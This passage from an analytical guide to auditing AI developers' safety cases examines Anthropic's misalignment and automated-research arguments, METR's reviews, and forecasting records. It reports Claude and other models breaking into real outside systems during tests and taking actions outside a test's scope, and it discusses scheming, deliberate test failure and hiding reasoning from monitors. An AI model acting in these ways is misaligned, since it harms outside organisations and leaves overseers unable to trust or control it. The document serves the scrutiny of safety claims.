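| Known misalignment does little harm | Anthropic has seen no hidden motives behind the misbehaviour it knows about |
| Severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Anthropic has not seen it in earlier models or in tests |
| Expected harm from context-dependent misalignment is low | The evidence is similar but weaker |
| Staff would probably stop a harmful plan | Monitoring would catch at least one attempt |

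Anthropic concedes that many of its claims would fail if Claim 1 were false, and the first limitation it lists is that covert capabilities might be stronger than it believes. The ratings do not show how much this dependence on Claim 1 matters, because Claim 1 affects two terms that are multiplied together.

Take severe pervasive misalignment, with invented numbers. If Claim 1 is true, suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that such misalignment exists, and 20 per cent of the harm would go unprevented. If Claim 1 is false, suppose the figures are 20 and 90 per cent. There is a 10 per cent chance that it is false. A careful analyst might allow for that doubt in each term separately, which gives averages of 2.9 and 27 per cent and a product of about 0.8 per cent. The correct calculation multiplies first and averages afterwards:

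0.9 × (1% × 20%) + 0.1 × (20% × 90%) = about 2.0%

Accounting for uncertainty in each term separately therefore understates the risk by a factor of 2.5, because misalignment is most likely to exist unnoticed in the same circumstances where nobody would prevent the harm. Anthropic thinks someone is "somewhat likely" to prevent harm from unknown pervasive misalignment, but Mowshowitz similarly objects that if tests and monitoring have already missed the misalignment, they are not very likely to stop the resulting harm.

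Anthropic argues that a model would usually have to try a harmful plan many times, that many of these attempts would happen where the company is monitoring, and that staff would detect at least one and respond. This argument is weaker if a single blind spot could hide every attempt. If monitoring has a 10 per cent chance of catching each of 50 attempts independently, the chance that it misses all of them is 0.5 per cent. If there is also a 10 per cent chance that one blind spot hides them all, the chance of missing everything rises to 10.5 per cent.

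Anthropic also combines four lines of evidence that severe pervasive misalignment does not exist. It says that experience with earlier models and the alignment assessment (a set of tests and reviews of how a model tends to behave) each make such misalignment "unlikely". Experiments with deliberately bad training and a review of how Anthropic trained these models each make it "somewhat unlikely". Together, Anthropic says, the four make it "very unlikely". That is a fair conclusion if they are largely independent. Suppose the chance starts at 50 per cent and each line cuts the odds to a third. Four independent lines would reduce the chance to about 1 per cent. If all four showed only that nobody had seen any misalignment, they would be worth little more than one line, which would leave the chance at 25 per cent. The real overlap is somewhere between these two cases, and an auditor should ask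 Anthropic to estimate it.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) provides evidence on whether the company would notice misbehaviour. It describes four cases in which Claude models got into real outside systems during tests. Anthropic's first search missed some of the relevant transcripts, and the company found the fourth case only in August. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar or worse severity. The wider search suggests that incidents this serious are rare, but the delay shows that misbehaviour can go unnoticed for months even when a model doesn't try to hide it.

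The category of "known" misalignment was also incomplete when the August report came out. Ten days earlier, the UK's AI Security Institute had reported that Mythos 5 took actions outside the scope of a test in 9 of 43 runs, and that these actions affected real people and organisations. Anthropic acknowledged in the August report that it had not yet reviewed the transcripts, and it published its findings in October in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

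The August report includes Claude's own review of the argument. Claude raised the reasonable concern that training might have taught the models to do well on the alignment assessment. But a model with strong covert capabilities could also write a misleading review, so Claude's review is not an independent check on Claim 1.

Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025) uses a similar form of argument. It proposes that a model is very unlikely to be able to cause severe harm by scheming if it fails tests of its ability to hide its actions and understand its own situation. An auditor should check this claim in the same way, by listing every safeguard and test result that would lose its value if the model had failed the tests on purpose.

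### Pathways that are not on the list

Anthropic also needs the risk through other pathways to be small. It argues that it thought carefully about how misalignment could lead to catastrophe and found these eight pathways. In the car experiment, people underestimated the causes that a diagram omitted, which is a reason to doubt this kind of confidence.

In 2025 Anthropic listed nine pathways, including leaks that sabotage the AI developer, but its August list of eight no longer includes that one. Anthropic may have a good reason, such as judging that leaks are not catastrophic enough, but an auditor should ask for it and check that the risk has not simply been left out of the total.

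Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's list of routes to catastrophe focuses too much on deliberate harm. The threat model leaves out sloppy code and honest mistakes, yet he reads the damage in the Hugging Face incident as mostly a by-product of models pursuing other ends. He also argues that dealing with eight dangers identified in advance is little evidence of safety from unforeseen ones. Anthropic could answer that a list of routes to catastrophe need not cover smaller incidents, and METR accepted in 2025 that low risk on all nine pathways indicated low risk overall.

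A company could partly test its list of risk pathways by freezing it and then checking whether each new incident, at any company, fits under one of the headings. If a quarter of incidents did not fit, the company should assign much more than a token share of the risk to "other pathways". The result would be more useful for minor incidents than for catastrophes, which may happen in different ways.

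### The chance that the argument itself is wrong

Even an argument with no visible gaps may contain a mistake that nobody has found. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg worked out what follows from this in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), using fears that the Large Hadron Collider might destroy the Earth as their main example. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then:

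P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

A safety argument gives only the chance of disaster if the argument is sound. Ord and his co-authors concluded that people should not trust a very small estimate when the chance of a flaw in the argument is much larger than the estimate. Suppose a company's argument gives a 0.01 per cent chance of catastrophe, but there is a 5 per cent chance that the argument is flawed, in which case the risk is 1 per cent. The overall risk is then about 0.06 per cent, six times the company's figure, and most of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

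Flaws of this kind occur even in very well-funded science. In 1954 American weapons designers expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing, an error that checking their arithmetic would not have revealed.

A model can be safe even when the argument for its safety is flawed, so a 5 per cent chance of a flawed argument does not mean a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe. The flaw could also have made the argument too pessimistic. Nobody has a good base rate for flaws in AI safety cases, so an auditor has to estimate one from evidence such as the number of errors reviewers find. The company can reduce the risk of relying on a flawed argument by making a second one that shares no assumptions with the first. If each had an independent 5 per cent chance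 of being flawed, the chance that both were flawed would be 0.25 per cent. However, a false Claim 1 would undermine both arguments if they both relied on it.

### METR's reviews of the sabotage reports

Outside reviewers can find flaws, and METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's arguments. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined the safety case for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic had made three general claims about Opus 4: it was unreliable at very complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. Anthropic then assessed each of the nine pathways. METR saw the unredacted report, obtained further private evidence and interviewed staff.

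METR rated the reasoning and evidence behind each claim, and separately recorded whether it agreed with it. It agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion, with every claim about a pathway and with the claim about complex tasks. It "mostly" agreed with the other two general claims. It found no critical issues, defined as those severe enough to make it reject the key conclusion. An earlier version of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. After Anthropic revised its report, METR listed 3 significant and 9 minor issues, some of them new.

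The main dispute was over hidden reasoning. Anthropic's evidence was about complex tasks, but METR thought Opus 4 might be able to do simpler, "instinctual" misaligned reasoning without writing it down. If so, Anthropic may have been overconfident about the model's goals and the reliability of monitoring. METR considered this unlikely, given its experience with earlier models. It also thought Opus 4 was too weak for such reasoning to create much risk, though this argument weakens as models improve.

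METR also made smaller criticisms of the structure. Anthropic had treated the model's vulnerability to hostile instructions as a sign that it could not carry out complex plans, but METR thought the two were almost unrelated. It also asked Anthropic to identify the critical evidence, so that readers would know which findings, if wrong, would change the conclusion. Auditors should ask this of every safety case. METR was not always precise either, since it called the risk "low" in its summary and "very low" later.

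In Anthropic's 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, one claim relied on the alignment assessment, and another was that the model could not undermine that assessment. METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but found several supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. Its main doubt was whether the assessment would detect misalignment in a model that recognised it was being tested. METR knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and suspected there was more. METR (2026) also used its own measurements of how long a task the model could complete, so it did not rely only on evidence Anthropic had chosen.

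METR added that it was more confident because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident or the discovery of a dramatic new ability. Anthropic did not have that evidence when it decided to release the model, so the argument for release was weaker at the time than METR's agreement suggests. Weeks without a major incident are good evidence against frequent, visible misbehaviour, but a model that hid its behaviour or waited for a better opportunity would have produced the same record. Anthropic revised its report while METR was working, and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the version of 3 March.

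In October, three METR researchers assessed the August argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They describe their work as relatively lightweight and based solely on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part. It made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions in response to Anthropic's feedback. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the review questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low. This agreement deserves less weight than METR's agreement in 2025, when METR could interview staff and ask for more evidence.

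METR does not automatically agree with Anthropic. It found that Anthropic's February argument about automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. For Google, Meta and OpenAI, the closest equivalent is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), but METR wrote that assessment itself, so someone else has to look for flaws in it.

### Stating how confident a safety case is

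The simplest way to state confidence does not assume independence. If a conclusion needs several claims to be true, the doubt about the conclusion is at most the sum of the doubts about the claims. With four claims at 90 per cent each, the chance that all four hold is between 60 and 90 per cent. Multiplying them gives 66 per cent, which is only one possibility in that range. If the three safeguards each fail 10 per cent of the time, the chance that all fail together could be anything from 0 to 10 per cent. A company that reports 0.1 per cent should have to show why the safeguards fail independently.

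Another method is Assurance 2.0, created by the safety researchers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. The developer records "defeaters", which are specific reasons why a claim might be false or might not follow from the evidence, and then answers each one or lists it as a remaining doubt. This is a thorough way to meet audit question 4, on writing down why a forecast might be wrong. OpenAI plans to have an independent team member write a dissenting report, which would be a natural place for such a list.

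Researchers have had less success with formulas that calculate confidence in a whole argument. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed proposed techniques in 2017 and showed that these could give implausible results. Most proponents had given an example where the answer looked sensible, but few had tested whether the technique worked in practice. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), Barrett, Fox and colleagues applied Assurance 2.0 to an argument that a model could not help much with cyberattacks. They found it hard to put numbers on their confidence, but trying to do so helped them improve the argument.

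A company can still give numbers for the few claims that matter most. Anthropic might write: "We are 90 per cent confident that our models lack strong covert capabilities. We put the yearly risk of catastrophe at no more than 0.1 per cent if they lack these capabilities, and no more than 5 per cent if they have them." These invented figures give an upper estimate of 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.59 per cent. A reader who was only 70 per cent confident that the models lack these capabilities could substitute that figure and get 1.57 per cent.

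## Checking for recorded predictions and feedback

A company that states how confident it is in a claim can later learn whether that confidence was justified, but only if it keeps the original prediction, decides in advance what would count against it, and checks it on a set date. Audit questions 9, 11 and 12 cover these steps. Companies have published parts of such a record, and the events of 2026 tested several of their claims.

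### Conditions that would undermine a claim

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report contains a table of 13 claims on which its argument about sabotage depends. Next to each claim are one or more events that would cast doubt on it. Five of the rows include numbers:

| Claim | Event that would cast doubt on it |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's tests can detect abilities, such as deception, that would undermine its alignment audit | A new method lets a model fail less than half as often as Claude Opus 4.6 on any of the sabotage tests |
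| The model has no new abilities that would make the alignment audit unreliable | A new model's reasoning improves on Opus 4.6 by at least three months of progress at the early-2025 pace |
| Safeguards outside the model still work | A model scores above 60% on SHADE-Arena, a test of doing a hidden harmful task without a monitor noticing |
| Many forms of monitoring show what the model is doing | Fewer than 25 technical staff can see its behaviour in a setting where sabotage is possible |
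| Progress is gradual | A new model gets five times as much reinforcement learning, or gains equal to five times the computing power |

The condition about reasoning was probably met within weeks. Mowshowitz describes the jump from Opus 4.6 to Claude Mythos Preview as being as large as several ordinary releases combined. Anthropic published a new alignment risk assessment for Mythos Preview on 7 April instead of relying on the February argument, which is the right response when a condition in such a table is met.

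Anthropic still can't score the table as a set of forecasts, because it contains no probabilities or dates. Some conditions also depend on judgement, such as whether an audit finding is "major" or a decline in test scores has a "clear benign explanation". An auditor should ask Anthropic to record in its next report, for all 13 rows, which events occurred and when.

None of the 16 staff in Anthropic's February survey thought it likely that Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer to one of the survey's questions as a no. METR recommended a larger sample, finer-grained answers and more leading indicators. Finer answers matter because the result would be "none" whether all 16 people put the chance at 40 per cent or at 1 per cent. The three months ended in May 2026, so Anthropic could have scored the staff's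 answers if it had collected probabilities and defined "replace".

### Goals with dates

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap sets target dates for safety work and includes a public log of what happened to each goal. By 19 October 2026, the log listed five goals as met or broadly met and one as retired.

One of the five goals was to build an internal team or system that finds more substantial weaknesses than Anthropic's bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find ways around its safeguards. Anthropic compared an automated system with the bounty hunters on 8 questions and 3 versions of its biological filters. The system matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 combinations, and Anthropic declared the goal met more than two months early. Anthropic judged the result itself, but the test was clear.

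The other outcomes were less clear-cut. Anthropic moved the deadline for the first phase of an ambitious security project from 15 May to 30 September. It announced the change ten days before the original deadline and gave a reason. In October it considered the project "broadly achieved", though it had not given physical security the same attention. The retired goal was to keep Claude's behaviour in line with its constitution, the document that describes how Anthropic wants the model to behave. Anthropic had tested its alignment arguments and published the findings, but less extensively than it had intended.

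Anthropic can influence these plans, so they show how well it predicts its own work but little about how well it predicts harm. They matter for risk because Anthropic expects to have met most of these goals by the time its models can automate research. Of the six goals, one was delayed and one was retired, which is a relevant base rate for that expectation, though from a small sample.

### Promises to forecast

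OpenAI (2023) made forecasting a formal part of its first Preparedness Framework. A dedicated team would forecast changes in catastrophic risk, issue early warnings and send a monthly report to the Safety Advisory Group, the company's leadership and the board. OpenAI would strengthen its security if a model reached the High level, or if the team forecast that one would. It would act on forecasts because better security can take longer to build than a new model takes to train.

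OpenAI replaced that framework in April 2025. Its current process starts from tests of a particular model, though it still makes some forecasts. In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (June 2025), OpenAI said it expected upcoming models to reach High in biology. A month later it treated ChatGPT Agent as High, as a precaution. OpenAI had correctly predicted its own decision, but a precautionary label does not show that the model had the ability. The monthly reports were internal, so an outside auditor has to enter "not enough information" for whether the team made its forecasts and how accurate they were.

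The EU's code of practice similarly asks companies that sign its safety chapter to divide each major risk into tiers and estimate when they will have a model beyond the highest tier they have reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they have to explain their assumptions.

Anthropic's roadmap contains a statement close to this, that its models could plausibly fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams "as soon as early 2027". That gives an earliest date but no probability, so the statement will not have been wrong if nothing happens by 2030. Only an earlier arrival could count against it. A forecast of, to use invented figures, "a 30 per cent chance by March 2027 and 60 per cent by December" could be scored.

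### The sixfold buffer

Anthropic's first policy depended on a forecast of how quickly models improve. It called for tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better training methods. Warning levels had to be low enough that a model just below one would need more than six times the effective compute to become dangerous. This buffer was larger than the fourfold gap between tests, so a model should always be tested again before becoming dangerous.

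Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a score of 70, and scores rise by 8 points with each doubling of compute. A sixfold increase in compute is about 2.6 doublings, or 21 points, so the warning level should be set at 49. If scores actually rise by 12 points per doubling, a model at 49 reaches 70 after only 1.75 doublings, or 3.4 times the compute, which is before the next test is due.

The buffer therefore works only if the company can predict the rate of improvement. Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that it could not do this with confidence. It saw minimal risk at the time because abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but said numerical predictions might become necessary later. By August 2026, Anthropic was acknowledging, as a limitation of its misalignment argument, that relevant abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale". Its original reason for not making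 numerical predictions had therefore become much weaker.

The 2024 review deserves credit under question 12 because Anthropic looked for its own failures and published them. Anthropic's next step would be to predict each new model's test scores before training ends, with 90 per cent ranges, and then publish which scores fell within them. Mowshowitz also wanted the August risk report to project risk from future models, which the report did not attempt for misalignment.

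### Eleven months without filters

From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological-misuse filters did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to its models and rate the answers. About 50,000 people had access and produced some 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). A setting intended for internal use had switched off the blocking and the logging, so the usual reviews could not reveal the gap.

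Anthropic then had a model check every message the contractors had sent. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read those 62 and a sample of 30 others, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

The gap undermines the February rating of the risk from known biological weapons, which Anthropic has since raised from "very low" to "low". The February report did not consider the contractor platforms as a route to harm, so better estimates for the routes it listed would not have fixed the mistake.

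The gap does not affect Anthropic's uplift results, which measure what a model can do without filters. Nor does it contradict the 2025 prediction about publicly known ways to bypass the filters, which had held for more than six months by February. But that prediction covered only one way the safeguards could fail, and about 50,000 people had unfiltered access throughout those months.

Finding no misuse is weak evidence that the gap was harmless. Righetti estimated that 0.3 in every million people with biology PhDs would attempt a biological attack each year. Even if all 50,000 contractors had such PhDs, we would expect only 0.015 attackers among them a year. Finding no misuse was therefore very likely whether or not the gap was dangerous. A determined attacker might have sought out the work, and Anthropic thinks they could probably have got a job at one of its vendors.

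Anthropic's most useful conclusion was that similar problems it does not know about are now more likely. That conclusion would be easier to use if it included a probability. In the earlier worked example, a 10 per cent chance of a long safeguard failure nearly tripled the estimated risk. A company that has just discovered an eleven-month failure would have trouble defending a probability much lower than 10 per cent.

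### Models that entered real systems

Anthropic reported that the earliest of the four known intrusions by Claude models happened in January 2026 and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic therefore already had a transcript of the intrusion when it rated the sabotage risk "very low but not negligible" in its February risk report, which was mainly about Opus 4.6, but nobody found the intrusion until August. The models were told during the tests that they were in a simulation without internet access, but an outside partner's configuration error had connected them to the internet.

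Mowshowitz writes that events at OpenAI, where the Hugging Face incident began, prompted Anthropic's search. CNN reported a similar case at Meta in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026), and The Indian Express reported one at Google in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). An auditor should check each company's documents for earlier claims that its test environments were isolated, because the incidents are most directly relevant to those claims.

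At Anthropic, the incidents weaken the claim that many forms of monitoring show what its models are doing, but they have less effect on the claim that the models lack dangerous long-term goals. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. Anthropic had described both faults in earlier system cards, and neither requires a hidden plan.

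One of the February conditions is hard to resolve. It would be met if a model that had passed an alignment audit attempted an "egregiously misaligned action" that could substantially raise the risk from one of the listed pathways. Breaking into a company's systems may be egregious, but the January model was an early version that might not have been audited, and it is debatable whether the break-in made a catastrophe more likely. If careful people can disagree about whether a condition has been met, the company should rewrite it before the next incident.

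The incidents also do not refute the "very low" rating itself, because no catastrophe followed. On 25 June Anthropic corrected the summary of a system card from "low" to "very low" alignment risk. Seven weeks later it raised the rating to "low", citing uncertainty after the incidents. Claude's review of the August report, quoted by The Next Web, described the increase as "genuinely contested inside the company". Recording each person's estimate would have preserved that disagreement and let Anthropic check later who was closer.

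How often such incidents happen depends on what counts as one. Anthropic's first search found three intrusions in about 141,000 transcripts where Claude might have had internet access, or one in 47,000. The UK AI Security Institute found incidents in 9 of 43 runs, about one in five, but it had deliberately given the model internet access and counted a wider range of actions. A forecast of next year's incident rate would be meaningless unless it specified which actions count and what internet access the model has.

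### A figure just below two

In the public version of its August report, Anthropic described AI's effect on its research speed as significant but short of a doubling. A doubling of progress is central to its threshold for automated research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was a factor just below two, and it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

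"Less than two" and "about two" both describe 1.97 accurately, but they would give readers very different impressions. The error range around this central estimate is wide on both sides, so there is almost an even chance that the true figure is above 2. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, which reduces that chance but does not make it small.

In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR also estimated that abilities were improving about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. That same week, Anthropic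 said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its assessment, concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic seemed to have crossed it already. If Cotra is right, dramatic acceleration came before the "early 2027" date in Anthropic's roadmap.

Outsiders can record these estimates but cannot fully check them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could share its overall conclusions freely and described the important redactions. An auditor could ask Anthropic to deposit the redacted figures under seal and release them once they are no longer commercially sensitive.

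### How well forecasters have predicted AI progress

Companies that want outside forecasts of AI progress should first look at the forecasters' record. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and subject experts how likely an AI system was to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Superforecasters put the chance at 2.3 per cent and the experts at 8.6 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025.

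Across four questions about AI test results, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 per cent to the outcomes that occurred, and experts 24.6 per cent. Four questions are a small sample, and they are not independent, because underestimating language models in general would have made all four forecasts worse.

Forecasters have also made predictions that were far too high, such as those for the laboratory trial with 153 novices. These results suggest that people have underestimated how fast AI test scores rise and overestimated how quickly those scores turn into practical help. A company that responded to the mathematics result by raising every risk forecast could therefore make its biology forecasts less accurate.

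The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, changed its forecasts sharply in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of 10 November 2026. All the update's authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, the author with the earliest forecast had given even odds of its arriving before 2029. They also now give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

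The revised forecast may be better than the old one or an overreaction, and neither can be scored until the predicted dates arrive. Someone should keep both versions and define "a substantial deliberate slowdown" now, because otherwise almost any delay could be called one to excuse a missed forecast.

Several recent forecast revisions also share evidence, so a company that cites three of these forecasts may have little more than one piece of evidence. The AI Futures Project based its revision mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company. Mowshowitz writes that METR's assessment of Anthropic moved many people towards earlier dates, and Cotra thanks two members of the AI Futures Project for comments on the article about it.

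### A one-page prediction log

A company can start its own record with a single page. The log below, dated 4 January 2027, uses an invented company and invented probabilities. Each entry concerns something the company will know within about a year and supports a conclusion it has already published.

| Prediction | Chance | Counts as true if | Scoring date | Conclusion at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
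| 1. Our biological filters will have a long gap | 25% | A review finds 30 days in a row in 2027 when they did not run on traffic we said they covered | 31 January 2028 | Risk from known biological weapons is low |
| 2. A model will enter an outside system without permission during a test | 20% | We or the system's owner confirm an intrusion that happened before 1 July 2027 | 31 July 2027 | Our test environments are isolated |
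| 3. Our next major model will reach the warning level on our virus-design test | 40% | It scores 0.600 or more on the saved version of the test; void if we release no major model by 30 June | 15 July 2027 | Our models are below the biology threshold |
| 4. Monitoring will catch at least 45 of 50 planted sabotage attempts | 70% | Outside testers plant them in May, and staff flag at least 45 within 24 hours | 15 June 2027 | We would notice a harmful plan |
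| 5. AI will have at least doubled our rate of progress | 60% | An outside assessor's central estimate for mid-2027, compared with 2024, is 2.0 or more | 30 September 2027 | We have not crossed the automated-research threshold |

For each line, the company also keeps the separate estimates, the rule for combining them and the best reason the forecast might be wrong. For entry 2, five staff might have given estimates of 5, 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent before talking to each other, with a median of 20. The best argument for a higher figure might be that staff will now search transcripts more thoroughly and find intrusions they would have missed before.

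The auditor gets a copy of the log on the day the company records it. If the company revises a forecast, it adds a dated line and leaves the old one in place. The auditor also chooses at least one of the five predictions, since a company that picks them all can pick easy ones. Someone who did not make the forecasts decides how they turned out.

Entries 1 and 2 resolve as "no" if nobody looks. The January intrusion, for example, would have counted as "no" in any check before August. The company therefore has to commit to a minimum search, such as reviewing every transcript from tests where a model could have reached the internet, and rescore an entry if evidence turns up later.

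Suppose only predictions 2 and 5 come true. The Brier score is then about 0.30, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50 per cent to everything. Five forecasts are too few to judge the company's calibration, but it can still learn from its largest errors. The review should start with entries 2 and 4, where the company was too confident in its ability to contain and monitor its models. Several years of twice-yearly logs would provide enough entries to check whether events given a 20 per cent chance happen about a fifth of the time.

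### Hindsight

People who know how something turned out tend to think it was easier to predict than it was. Before Richard Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people how likely various outcomes were, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. They later asked the same people to recall their answers. In *I knew it would happen* (1975), they reported that people generally remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had to events they believed had occurred. A written log prevents forecasters from misremembering their predictions in this way, but an auditor who knows the outcomes can still overestimate how predictable they were.

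A fair audit of the February report counts all its warnings, most of which have not come true, and not just the sentences an auditor will notice today because they seem to anticipate the intrusions or the missing filters. It also judges the report by what Anthropic could have known at the time. The January transcript already existed, so an auditor can reasonably ask why nobody had searched for cases like it. But it would be unfair to criticise the report for omitting what Mythos 5 did months later.

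Before reading about an incident, the auditor can list the evidence available on the date of the forecast. For less famous incidents, the auditor can also give the original forecast to a second rater who does not know what happened. If the two ratings differ widely, knowledge of the outcome has probably influenced one of them.

Hindsight can also make a forecaster look too good. A year without a catastrophe was likely even if the risk was much higher than Anthropic thought, so it is only weak evidence for a rating of "very low". For the same reason, the search of the contractors' messages is only weak evidence that the missing filters did not matter. Anthropic's reasoning in February would have been the same if nobody had ever discovered the intrusions or the gap, so those discoveries should not affect the February report's scores on audit questions 1 to 10.

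## A worked audit of one published finding

In February 2026 Anthropic rated the catastrophic risk from automated research "very low". Its argument for the rating takes up only five pages of the risk report, so an auditor can check all of it. Outside reviewers later agreed with the rating but found the argument inadequate.

### The claim and its evidence

Anthropic described three dangers. Very fast research could upset the balance of power within or between countries. A model with dangerous goals could exploit the technology it was helping to create. AI that automates AI research could speed up progress so much that many other risks arrive sooner. Anthropic thought the stakes might be several times those of any other risk in the report, so a mistaken rating would be unusually serious.

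The argument has three steps. Claude Opus 4.6 can't do the job of an entry-level researcher. It is therefore a long way from automating all of Anthropic's AI research, which the company treats as an early sign of what AI could do in other fields. The risk of catastrophe is therefore very low. Nearly all the evidence concerns the entry-level researcher:

| Evidence | Result | Does it support "very low"? |
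|---|---|---|
| Hard problems from a public software test | Solved 21.24 of 45 on average | Somewhat, though these problems are only part of a researcher's work |
| First set of internal research tests | At or near the top score on most tasks | No, the tests are saturated |
| Second set of internal research tests | 0.613, against a rule-out cut-off of 0.6 | No, the model passed the cut-off |
| Survey of 16 technical staff | None thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months | Yes, if the answers are reliable |
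| Pace of improvement | "Relatively steady" over about a year, with low confidence | Weakly |

If the model had scored below 0.6, Anthropic would have concluded that it was weaker than an entry-level researcher. It scored 0.613, so Anthropic can no longer use this test to show that it is weaker, but the score doesn't show that it is as good as an entry-level researcher. The person who designed the tests set the cut-off by judgement, and Anthropic gave no error range for the score. If the designer had chosen 0.65, Anthropic would have concluded from the same score that the model was weaker.

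Another result passed its threshold, which was a 100-fold speedup. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a commentary on LessWrong, reports that Opus 4.6 achieved a 427-fold speedup on one task with an experimental set of tools. Anthropic associated a 300-fold speedup with about 40 hours of expert work. In the model's system card, Anthropic admitted that most of its automated tests "no longer provide useful evidence" for ruling out a dangerous level of autonomy (quoted in lifearchitect, 2026, *The Memo*).

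The estimate of steady progress is hard to check because later evidence conflicts. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, Anthropic later said that the length of task AI systems can reliably handle was doubling every four months, down from seven, which suggests acceleration. The three Claude models in the same article don't show this. Their task length rose from 4 minutes to 90 in the first year, about four and a half doublings, and from 90 minutes to 12 hours in roughly the next year, three doublings. Anthropic was right to attach low confidence to its estimate, so the staff survey is the main support for the rating.

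### What 16 answers can show

The survey asked whether better software around the model could make it a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher within three months, with a probability above 50 per cent. Suppose the 16 respondents were a random sample, and a share p of all technical staff would have said yes. The chance that all 16 say no is (1 − p)^16. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives:

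p = 1 − 0.05^(1/16) = about 17%

The result is therefore compatible with about one in six staff thinking the model would probably be able to replace a junior colleague by May. Anthropic would have needed 59 respondents, all saying no, to bring the upper bound down to 5 per cent.

The count of zero is also open to question. Five of the 16 originally chose some answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of the five never directly answered the question. The bound depends heavily on how an auditor treats these people:

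| Way of counting | "Yes" answers | Upper 95% bound on the share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's published count | 0 of 16 | 17% |
| Leave out the person who never answered directly | 0 of 15 | 18% |
| Count that person as a yes | 1 of 16 | 26% |
| Count all five original answers as yes | 5 of 16 | 55% |

The last row is an extreme case, because people who misread a question should be allowed to correct their answers. But nobody checked whether any of the other 11 had misread it the opposite way.

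None of these bounds is exact, because Anthropic did not choose respondents at random. It deliberately included staff from general research channels and infrastructure roles, an improvement on its earlier surveys of heavy users. Some of the respondents' experience was with versions of the model before the final one.

Even with a perfect sample, we would not know how likely staff thought the event was, because "unlikely" could mean 5 per cent or 45 per cent. If a catastrophe could happen only after the model had replaced entry-level researchers, someone who meant 45 per cent would estimate the risk of catastrophe to be nine times as high as someone who meant 5 per cent, other things being equal.

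Less reassuringly, the median respondent in the same survey estimated that the model raised their productivity by 100 per cent, with estimates ranging from 30 to 700 per cent. In August 2025, Anthropic had surveyed 132 engineers and researchers, who reported a gain of 50 per cent, according to The AI Report's *Anthropic Study Reveals AI's Impact on Its Own Engineers' Productivity*. The two groups differ and people are poor judges of their own productivity, so the higher figure does not prove acceleration. An auditor would still want to know why Anthropic gave this evidence so little weight.

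### METR's review

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* rated five of the claims in the argument. METR had seen the survey questions, summaries of the follow-up conversations and some results of Anthropic's internal monitoring, none of which were public.

| Anthropic's claim | METR's rating of the reasoning | Did METR agree? |
|---|---|---|
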